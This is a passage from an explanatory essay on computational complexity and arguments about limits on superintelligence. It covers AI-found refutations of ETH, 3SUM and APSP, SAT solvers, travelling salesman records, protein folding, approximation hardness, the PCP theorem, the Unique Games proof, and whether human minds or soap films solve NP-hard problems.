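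The true constant is far larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound would beat exhaustive search only above about 10³² variables if C were 2. If C were 3, it would do so only above about 10¹²⁶ variables, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, where the guaranteed running time beats exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

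Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves OpenAI's main bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 decimal digits. The threshold comes from one of the algorithm's settings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of variables and clauses, rounded up, divided by 2¹⁷ (131,072) and rounded down. If the result is zero, the algorithm checks all the assignments. The method in the main text has an even higher threshold and does the same on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

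So the refutation overturned a central conjecture about 3-SAT but didn't make it faster to solve any formula that could fit in a computer. These thresholds apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, and a later algorithm might do better. A month after the originals, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had found an elementary refutation only 18 pages long. A simpler proof doesn't necessarily give a faster program, but it may help others find one.

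The new algorithms also do not speed up every other NP-complete problem. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that they bring no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. A fast 3-SAT algorithm can solve any problem in NP once that problem is translated into 3-SAT, but the translation can add many variables. One natural translation of the travelling salesman problem uses a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, or n² variables for n cities. Even an algorithm that took 2^(0.01v) steps on v variables would need 2^(0.01n²) steps, which is more than 2ⁿ when there are more than 100 cities.

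The refutation matters for the weak form of the argument against superintelligence, which depends on running times rising so steeply that a better machine gains little. Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an older and weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. This would rule out 2^(L^0.99), for example, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Many of the old lower bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, the old hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the replacement still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. But the replacement is also unproved, and it too concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit.

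### Small changes in the exponent

Two other standard conjectures were refuted the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. A similar conjecture put the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Both refutations are in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which writes up and strengthens a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The exponents are now 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

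If the new 3SUM algorithm had the same hidden constants as the old one, it would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the algorithm to halve the steps. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch proposes a new conjecture that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, which would stand "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm.

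### When growth rates predict practical difficulty

Asymptotic results can still be useful in practice. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow defended hardness conjectures as signs that certain problems are extremely difficult. One of his examples was edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. For two texts of n letters each, the standard method fills in a table with n² entries. If each text were as long as the human genome, about 3 billion letters, a processor that filled in a billion entries a second would need nearly 300 years.

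Fortnow thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove these conjectures in the near future. One of them, a strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved ten years later, along with the original hypothesis. The strong version had been the main reason to believe that no algorithm for edit distance could run much faster than n² time. But the refutation didn't provide a faster algorithm, and Fortnow now notes that a consequence of a false hypothesis can still be true.

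Growth rates are a good guide when the constants are small and the gap between the rates is wide. Even for a 100 × 100 table, the determinant takes a few hundred thousand multiplications, while the permanent, by the best known method, would take about 40,000 years on the computer in the earlier example. Polynomial algorithms with huge exponents are also uncommon, and people often improve them. The first fast test for prime numbers that is provably always right, published in 2002, took roughly d¹² steps for a number with d digits, and within a few years mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 6.

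Growth rates are also a good guide when the answer must be exact. Chess programmers have built tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. One widely used set needs about 1 gigabyte for positions with up to five pieces, 150 gigabytes for six pieces and 17 terabytes for seven. Each extra piece multiplies the storage by more than a hundred, so perfect play runs into exponential growth even on the standard board. Engines that look only for very good moves can beat a grandmaster without the tables.

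The prediction is most reliable when someone can choose the size of the problem. Cryptographers can lengthen a key until the best known attack is hopeless, while adding little computation for the people who use it, as long as typical keys are hard to find and not just the worst ones. A city planning its bus routes has no opponent who can make the problem larger. Anyone deriving a limit on AI from a growth rate therefore has to specify the task, its size and how good the answer must be. This is straightforward for a cipher, but for scientific research or political strategy it is hard even to say how to measure the size of the input.

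## Worst cases and the cases that occur

NP-hardness is a claim about a problem's hardest instances, which may never come up in practice. Average-case hardness is a different concept that concerns typical instances, and it depends on the distribution they are drawn from.

Average-case hardness is defined for a distribution, which gives each instance of length n a probability. A problem is hard on average for that distribution if there is a fixed error rate, such as 10%, that every polynomial-time algorithm meets or exceeds on random instances once n is large enough. For a yes-or-no problem, this rate has to be below 50%, because tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time.

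Suppose the registrar from the earlier example has only three exam slots, and a coin toss decides whether each pair of courses shares a student. Deciding whether three slots are enough is NP-complete. But four courses that all clash can't fit into three slots. 100 courses contain about 3.9 million groups of four, and each group has a 1 in 64 chance of clashing in all six pairs, so on average about 61,000 groups do. A program that looks for such a group will almost always find one and correctly answer "no".

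A different distribution can make the same problem much harder. If each course clashes with only about 4.7 others on average, the four-way clashes mostly disappear, and about half of random instances have a possible timetable. The hardest random instances occur near that average.

A problem that is hard on average is also hard in the worst case, but nobody has shown the reverse for NP-complete problems. P ≠ NP could be true even if every problem in NP were easy on average. This is one of five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995.

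The permanent is as hard to compute for random tables as it is in the worst case. Suppose a program computes the permanent correctly for nearly all random tables whose entries are remainders modulo a large prime. To find the permanent of any such n × n table A, we pick a random table R and run the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R. Each of these tables, taken by itself, is random, so the program will probably get them all right. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the n + 1 values determine it, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A. Nobody has found a similar method for an NP-complete problem.

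### SAT solvers

Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. The formulas can have millions of variables and clauses, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). Solvers often succeed on them, even though checking every assignment would take far too long with only 100 variables.

Most modern solvers use a method from the 1990s called conflict-driven clause learning. Take a large formula that includes the clauses "not-p or not-q or r", "not-p or not-r or s" and "not-q or not-s". The solver repeats four steps:

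1. It guesses a value for a variable. Suppose it sets p to true, then u and v, and then q.
2. It works out what the guesses force. When every part of a clause but one is false, the last part has to be true. With p and q true, the first clause forces r to be true, and the second clause then forces s to be true.
3. If a clause becomes false, it traces the cause. Here the third clause is false because q and s are both true. Tracing s back through r leads to p and q, so the solver adds a new clause, "not-p or not-q".
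4. It goes back to the point where the new clause first forces something. It cancels the guesses for u, v and q but keeps p, and the new clause makes q false.

The new clause excludes a quarter of all assignments. A simpler program would change only q, and could hit the same conflict each time it tried new values for u and v. If a conflict remains when no guesses are left to cancel, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the added clauses form a proof that another program can check. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) also lists refinements, such as restarting the search occasionally and scoring variables to decide which to guess next.

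In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle the open question of whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Each number becomes a variable, and each triple becomes two clauses, such as "3 or 4 or 5" and "not-3 or not-4 or not-5". A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825, which have more than 10²³⁵⁵ possible colourings. The researchers split the problem into about a million parts, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

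The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas if the clauses are random. Difficulty depends mostly on the number of clauses per variable. Below about 4.27, nearly all large random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable, and above it nearly all are unsatisfiable. When Zhang and colleagues ran a standard solver on random formulas with 75 variables, the median number of guesses peaked near this threshold. Formulas with few clauses have many solutions, and with many clauses the solver soon runs into contradictions. Near the threshold, a wrong guess may not cause a conflict until the solver has made many more guesses. *Natural Language Satisfiability*, a 2025 paper on sets of ordinary sentences, reports a similar narrow band of hard problems and recommends drawing test questions from it, because random questions from elsewhere are often trivial.

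Near the threshold, proving a formula unsatisfiable becomes impractical at several hundred variables. Formulas well above the threshold are easier, but still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for any fixed ratio above the threshold, random formulas almost always need exponentially long proofs of the kind that clause learning produces.

### Why practical formulas are easier

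The usual explanation is that practical formulas have structure that random ones lack. Researchers have tried to make this idea more precise in several ways, but none explains everything.

One explanation for solvers' success is that many formulas have a small backdoor. This is a set of variables whose values, once assigned, leave a formula that is easy to solve. With a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs to try only about a million combinations, however many other variables there are. Some practical formulas have small backdoors. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported one of 12 variables in a logistics formula with nearly 7,000. But finding a small backdoor can be a hard problem, so its existence doesn't explain how a solver finds it.

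Another proposed explanation is low treewidth. If a line joins every two variables that share a clause, treewidth measures how far the resulting network is from being a tree. A formula with n variables and treewidth k can be solved in roughly 2ᵏ × n steps. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two sets of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same number of clauses per variable. One set came from ladder-shaped networks, which have low treewidth, and the other from random networks with three lines at each point. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had a median of 117 conflicts on the ladder formulas and 5,550 on the others. So treewidth can make a large difference when everything else is nearly equal. However, solvers also cope with many industrial formulas whose treewidth appears far too high for this explanation.

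Practical formulas also tend to have community structure, which means that their variables fall into groups with many clauses inside each group and few between groups. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) notes that solvers tend to be faster on such formulas, but proves that SAT is still NP-hard when restricted to them. For example, adding thousands of small, separate, easy formulas to a hard one produces a formula with excellent community structure, but the hard part is as hard as before. According to the paper, there is probably no single explanation for solvers' speed on practical formulas.

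How hard a formula is to solve also depends on the method. Verma's formulas all consist of rules about whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Green and colleagues point out that clause learning can take exponential time on rules like these, while Gauss–Jordan elimination, a relative of the method that computes determinants quickly, takes polynomial time.

### The travelling salesman

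The *Washington Post* once reported that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes this claim and points out that it assumes a computer has to check every route. The number of possible routes through all 81,998 bars is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, but in March 2025 William Cook of Waterloo and three colleagues finished proving that theirs was the shortest.

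The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found the route within days of receiving the data, using a heuristic that doesn't guarantee the shortest route. Proving that no shorter route exists took about two more months. The proof relied on a relaxed version of the problem in which a route can use a fraction of a link between two bars, as long as the fractions at each bar add up to two. Every real route satisfies this rule, so the shortest relaxed solution can't be longer than the shortest real route.

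The relaxed solution may consist of separate loops, so the program adds rules to prevent this. One such rule requires the links leaving any group of bars to add up to at least two. Each added rule can raise the minimum length. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link and splits the routes into two branches, those that use the link and those that don't. The proof is complete when the minimum in every branch reaches the length of the known route.

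The Waterloo team had already solved four other large road-map problems:

| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems searched | Processor time, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| 81,998 South Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

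The largest problem needed by far the fewest subproblems. The team had put more effort into each subproblem, but they also wonder whether they were lucky. The record for any kind of travelling salesman problem is a much older and slightly larger chip-design problem, with 85,900 points. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the record to 2005 and 2006, and nobody seems to have beaten it since.

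Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty even within one problem. University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a 33,708-city problem with no proven shortest route, although the best known route is within 0.031% of the minimum. Researchers can also construct hard cases deliberately. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed maps on which the number of rules needed to prevent separate loops grows exponentially. On these maps, the solving time of Concorde, the program behind the Waterloo records, also grows exponentially.

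### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain lies on a grid and each amino acid is either water-avoiding (H) or water-loving (P). The task is to find a fold that puts as many pairs of H's as possible next to each other, not counting pairs that are already neighbours along the chain. For example, the best fold for the chain HPPH is a U, which puts its two H's next to each other.

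In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this problem is NP-hard on three-dimensional grids, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and four colleagues proved the same for flat grids. Both proofs use artificial chains. Berger and Leighton designed theirs so that a perfect fold exists only if a given set of objects fits into a given set of boxes.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, cited protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty when arguing that AI would not improve itself explosively. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a 2020 contest very accurately. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

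AlphaFold predicts where a protein's atoms will be from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. The related sequences help because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured. It does not solve the problem from the 1998 proofs, because it doesn't search for the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain and its predictions aren't guaranteed to be correct. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those that switch between shapes.

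Natural proteins are unlikely to be worst cases, because they have to fold in living cells. Many small proteins fold in under a second. A chain that took years to fold, or that folded into a different shape each time, would be useless to an organism, so natural selection has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. The artificial chains in the proofs did not undergo this selection.

### Structure that someone can name in advance

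These successes support a general reply to anyone who sees NP-hardness as a limit on AI: real problems have structure. This explains little if people call a problem structured only after a program has solved it. The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so any method that does well must suit the problems it is used on. Predicting the next success requires identifying the relevant structure and checking for it before running the program.

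The protein case meets this standard fairly well, since biologists had reasons to expect natural chains to fold easily before AlphaFold existed. SAT now offers a more direct test. Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas, each from a single source, and had an AI coding agent write specialized solvers for each family. The agent saw 80% of the formulas, and the researchers tested its solvers on the rest. The agent's best solver was faster than the strongest of four recent competition winners in 121 families. On average across the 189 families, the agent's solvers were about five times faster, including the time needed to check their answers.

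Many of these programs identify the problem that a formula encodes. One detects that a formula describes placing rooks on a chessboard, and proves it unsatisfiable by counting more rooks than rows. About 97% of the programs check whether a formula has the expected structure and reject it if it doesn't, so the structure is written down in the code. But the agent had examples from each family to learn from, and in about a third of the families it found nothing that beat the existing solvers. The experiment doesn't show that a new kind of problem will have structure that anyone can exploit.

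Structure also helps only if the method uses it. People can easily see that eight pigeons don't fit into seven holes if each hole holds only one. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for the kind of reasoning behind clause learning, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. In Verma's tests, Glucose had 7 conflicts with four pigeons and three holes, and 7,100 with eight pigeons and seven holes.

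Some problems are hard even though nobody designed them to be. In a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet, some neighbouring atoms tend to line up and others to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. Finding the lowest-energy arrangement in three dimensions is NP-hard, and the material itself usually gets stuck in a higher-energy one as it cools. Hard cases also arise in industry. *FrontierOR* (2026) collected 180 optimization tasks from leading operations research journals, and nearly half of the reference runs on its large instances took more than an hour.

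### Language models on hard instances

Language models do poorly at solving hard formulas just by reading them. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counted how often a model got both right. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, got both right in 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% of pairs with 50 variables, where only about a fifth of its runs finished. A conventional solver handles formulas of this size almost instantly. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

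Formulas that are hard for a solver aren't necessarily hard for a language model. Verma gave both sets of network formulas to three open-weight models. Two scored 20 and 17 percentage points higher on the ladder formulas, but the third scored 32 points lower on them. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses of some pigeonhole formulas, which doesn't change the logic, lowered one model's accuracy by an average of 93 points. Errors like these come from how the model processes a formula, so they aren't evidence that computational complexity limits it.

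Models do far better when they write programs to do the searching. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues had AI agents repeatedly revise existing SAT solvers, using only the 2024 competition's formulas for feedback. The best resulting solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's formulas, while that year's winner solved 334. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred of their special solvers into one that won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

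Results on a wider range of optimization problems are more mixed. The strongest model in *FrontierOR* came within 1% of a leading commercial solver's answer in the same time on only 39% of task instances. On a harder subset, the best success rate rose from 51% to 78% when the system could keep revising its programs.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which the researcher Dmitry Rybin gave the model five problems from MIPLIB, a standard library of optimization problems. Rybin reported that the model proved an answer was the best possible on three of them, including a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables, in 11 to 34 minutes each. MIPLIB's official records still listed all three as open in late November. On a fourth, according to Rybin, the model improved both the best known answer and the bound on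 how good an answer could be. It made no progress in two and a half hours on the fifth, a university timetabling problem far smaller than the routing problem.

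## Approximate answers and their limits

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1950s that people lack the time and information to compare every option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard rather than search for the best one. He called this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, can't compare every offer that might arrive, so they set a price and accept the first offer that reaches it.

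For many NP-hard problems, theorists have proved that guaranteeing even a fairly good answer is also NP-hard. P ≠ NP may therefore still be relevant even if intelligence mostly consists of satisficing, which means finding good answers rather than perfect ones.

The usual measure of such a guarantee is the approximation ratio. An algorithm has a ratio of 0.9 if, on every instance, its answer scores at least 90% of the best possible score. When the aim is to minimize something, such as the length of a route, the ratio is above 1. A ratio of 1.5 means the route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one.

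### How much hard problems differ

For the travelling salesman problem, the achievable ratio depends on which distances are allowed. If they can be any numbers, as air fares roughly can, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a fixed ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests around a table so that everyone sits between two friends. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. It becomes a travelling salesman problem if the guests are cities, with a distance of 1 between friends and 1,000,000 between strangers. If a friendly seating exists, the shortest tour has length 100, and an algorithm with a ratio of 1,000 would have to find a tour of at most 100,000. Such a tour can't put two strangers side by side, so the algorithm would have solved the seating problem.

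The shortest tour is easier to approximate with real distances, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Nicos Christofides found an algorithm with a ratio of 1.5 for such distances in 1976, and three researchers lowered the ratio very slightly in 2020. For points on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1. Arora's algorithm cuts the map into four squares, cuts each of those into four, and so on. It considers only tours that cross the cuts at a limited number of evenly spaced gates, which lets it solve the small squares first and combine the results. Adding gates shortens the detours needed to reach them but makes the computation longer.

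Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin for each point cuts half the lines on average. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm with a ratio of about 0.878. It has two steps:

1. It solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which each point can sit anywhere on a sphere with many dimensions. A line whose ends are separated by an angle θ, seen from the centre, scores (1 − cos θ)/2. This is 0 if the ends coincide and 1 if they are opposite each other. Computers can find an arrangement with almost the highest total score in polynomial time.
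2. It slices the sphere in half at random through the centre, and the two halves become the two groups.

For a triangle, the relaxed solution puts the three points 120° apart. Each line has a score of 0.75, for a total of 2.25, but a real division can cut at most two lines. A random slice separates two points at an angle θ with probability θ/180°, which is 2/3 here, so it cuts two lines on average. At any angle, this probability is at least 0.878 times the line's score, and the ratio is lowest at about 134°. The relaxed total is never below the best real cut, so the algorithm cuts, on average, at least 0.878 times the largest possible number of lines.

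MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight ways of setting them, so setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of such clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any larger fixed fraction unless P = NP. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, note that this is true even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

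Clique can hardly be approximated. In a network of n people, it is NP-hard to tell whether the largest group of mutual friends has at least n^0.9 members or at most n^0.1. For a million people, those numbers are about 250,000 and 4.

### The PCP theorem

Håstad's result and most other limits on approximation depend on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Arora and several other researchers proved in 1992. It states that any proof of a "yes" answer to an NP problem can be rewritten, without becoming too much longer, so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. The number of bits is the same however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the answer is no, every supposed proof fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

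An error in an ordinary proof can be confined to one place. For example, an unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that breaks only one of them, and someone who checked a few clauses at random would almost certainly miss it. The PCP format spreads any error across the whole proof, so a few random checks will probably find it.

The theorem limits approximation for the following reason.

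1. Take a formula, and turn each bit of a PCP-style proof that it is satisfiable into a variable.
2. For each random choice the checker could make, write clauses that are all true only if the bits it reads would pass. Together these clauses make a new formula.
3. If the original formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies the whole new formula. If not, every assignment fails at least half the checks, and so breaks at least a fixed share of the new clauses, such as 1%.
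4. An algorithm that always came within less than 1% of the maximum could tell these two cases apart. It would therefore solve SAT, and P would equal NP.

In 2005 Irit Dinur found a simpler proof, which increases the share of broken constraints in rounds. Each round roughly doubles the share that every assignment must break, up to a fixed level, and makes the problem only a constant factor larger. A share that starts at one in a million reaches that level in about 20 rounds. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding the original proof.

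### The Unique Games Conjecture

For some problems, the PCP theorem left a gap between the best algorithm and the proven limit. No known efficient algorithm for Max-Cut guaranteed more than 0.878 of the optimum, but Håstad's methods only ruled out ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that, if true, would close many such gaps.

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other. Suppose friends are each choosing a day of the week to visit, and the constraints are like "Ben comes two days after Ann". If all the constraints can be met together, a schedule is easy to find. Choosing a day for Ann determines Ben's day, which determines the next person's, and you need to try at most seven days for Ann. But if a few constraints conflict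 with the rest, following a single bad one can put everyone later in the chain on the wrong day. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell games in which 99% of the constraints can be met together from games in which at most 1% can, if the variables have enough possible values. The conjecture makes the same claim for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

Theorists soon showed that if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than 0.878 for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this result to all problems where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves a limited number of variables. Under the same assumptions, a relaxation much like Goemans and Williamson's gives the best ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve for each of these problems.

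Experts disagreed about whether Khot's conjecture was true. In 2018 researchers finished proving a weaker version, the 2-to-2 games conjecture. In an exposition of the proof, Bafna, Chou and Song (2018) called this result the strongest evidence so far for Khot's conjecture.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the full conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists separate papers from the same release that prove some of the main consequences directly. One proves that guaranteeing a ratio above 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Another concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network. A simple algorithm never picks more than twice as many points as necessary, and the paper proves that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below 2 is NP-hard.

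Experts have been slow to understand the proof. The day after its release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, called the paper "impossible to read … without AI help" and was struck by its "completely new bizarre code". Proofs of this kind use a code to turn each variable's value into a long string, so that a few spot checks can detect a string that doesn't encode any single value. In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey based on AI readings of the papers, Xie (2026) also classed the code as new, but found that the proof combines it with an existing theorem from the work on 2-to-2 games.

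Less than two weeks after the release, Gasarch (2026) reported in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow had obtained a better-written version from Claude. Gasarch expects enlightening accounts by humans to take time. Specialists are already building on the conjecture. On 1 December, Brakensiek and colleagues used it to study formulas with clauses of all lengths. Coin tosses are less effective for these formulas because they satisfy a one-variable clause only half the time. Brakensiek and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.8734 if P ≠ NP, though they still listed the conjecture as an assumption. The best ratio proven for an algorithm is 0.7968.

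Human researchers proved a related result shortly before OpenAI's release. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of the AI proof on 11 September and rushed to publish. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer and two doctoral students posted their 95-page paper three days later. The paper's result implies that even when a registrar knows that three exam slots are enough, finding a clash-free timetable with any fixed number of slots, such as 100, is NP-hard.

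### Guarantees and ability

If P ≠ NP, settling for approximate answers doesn't always avoid the difficulty. These theorems, which apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, support Walsh's remark that heuristics have limits too. Some of those limits are low. On MAX-3SAT, for example, a superintelligence using such an algorithm could not guarantee a better ratio than random assignment achieves on average.

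But this comparison also shows that a guaranteed ratio is a poor measure of ability, because it depends only on the worst case. For a random 3-SAT formula with a million variables and four million clauses, coin tosses leave about 500,000 clauses unsatisfied. A well-tuned program that starts from a random assignment and keeps changing one variable at a time will usually satisfy all four million. It is the better method, even though its guarantee can't exceed 7/8 either if P ≠ NP. The formulas in Håstad's proof come from translating other hard problems into PCP form, which engineers have no reason to do. Unique games can also be easier than their worst case. Arora, Khot and four colleagues showed in 2008 that they are easy to approximate when the network of constraints is well connected, as random networks usually are.

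In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches, since software now often solves or closely approximates practical instances of problems such as the travelling salesman. Teachers used to present NP-completeness as a reason to give up on a problem.

The largest travelling salesman problems show how close approximations can get. Keld Helsgaun's best tour for the World TSP, a test problem with 1,904,711 cities and towns, is about 7.5 million kilometres long. A lower bound computed with Concorde shows that this is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible tour. Another test problem has 100,000 points arranged so that a good tour draws the *Mona Lisa*. In 2009 Yuichi Nagata found a tour for it that is at most about 0.002% longer than the shortest. Christofides's algorithm guarantees only that a tour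 is at most 50% longer.

Helsgaun's program builds on a method that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973. It starts with a reasonable tour, removes a few links, reconnects the pieces in a shorter way, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. If two links cross on a flat map, for example, replacing them with two that don't cross always shortens the tour. The program is not guaranteed to find tours within anything close to 0.05% of the shortest length. Researchers know how good its World TSP tour is because they solved a relaxed version of that problem, as in the proof for the South Korean bars. They can therefore prove that an answer to one instance is very good, even though no one can guarantee equally good answers to all instances.

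A machine can also outperform people without coming this close to the optimum. Delivery routing is NP-hard, yet UPS reported that its route-planning software, ORION, cut the average driver's route by six to eight miles a day. The routes planned by the company's drivers and older tools evidently had room for improvement.

However, good approximations leave less for a superintelligence to add. No machine could shorten the World TSP tour by more than 0.05%. This agrees with the weak form's conclusion that greater intelligence would bring only small gains, but not with its explanation. The gains are small here because existing programs have already found a nearly optimal tour, and the gains would be just as small if P equalled NP. Approximation also does not help when only an exact answer counts. A proof with one false step does not establish its theorem, and a cipher key with seven-eighths of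 its digits right does not decrypt the message.

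## What complexity theory implies about human minds

Hardness theorems apply to anything that an ordinary computer can simulate without a large loss of speed. If a computer can simulate a brain this way, P ≠ NP limits people as much as it limits machines. If it can't, people might have an advantage that faster chips would never remove.

### Whether people solve NP-complete problems

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson finds no reason to believe that people can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and excellent reasons to believe that they can't. Anyone who could would also be able to factor enormous numbers, which people do much worse than computers. Aaronson doubts that people can even solve every problem in P efficiently without help. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, but hardly anyone could do it in their head for a thirty-digit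 number.

If brains have abilities that computers can't efficiently match, Aaronson thinks those abilities almost certainly have little to do with the problems complexity theorists usually study. Writing poetry, for example, might be hard in a way unconnected to NP-complete problems. Oddly, this would mean that no fast program could even recognize great poetry. If one could, writing a great poem would be an ordinary NP search for a text of a given length that passes the program's check.

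People might also be faster than any machine on special cases with an overall pattern. Aaronson's example, from around 2011, is the pigeonhole formula, but the AI-written solver has since used the same pattern by counting rooks and rows. Aaronson points out that anyone who argues from such patterns has to explain why no polynomial-time program could ever detect them.

### Soap films

Some people have suggested that simple physical processes solve NP-hard problems, which would make it more plausible that brains do too. The Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard, is to connect a set of points with the shortest possible network of lines, adding junctions where they help. Soap films tend to shrink, so if someone fixes pegs between two glass plates and dips the plates in soapy water, the film forms a short network that connects the pegs.

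In *P=NP* (2004), Bringsjord and Taylor argued from this that P equals NP. They claimed that the film finds the shortest network quickly, and that a computer can simulate any such ordinary process with only a polynomial slowdown. If so, a computer could solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. They gave little evidence that films still succeed with many pegs, but found it "exceedingly hard to see" how a film that worked for n pegs could fail for n + 1.

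A soap film can fail to form the shortest network because it stops shrinking once no small change would make it shorter. Suppose four pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 4 cm long and 3 cm wide. The shortest network has two junctions joined by a line parallel to the long sides, and its total length is about 9.2 cm. If that line is parallel to the short sides instead, the total is about 9.9 cm. The film would have to stretch to 10 cm to get from the longer network to the shorter one, so it stays in the longer one.

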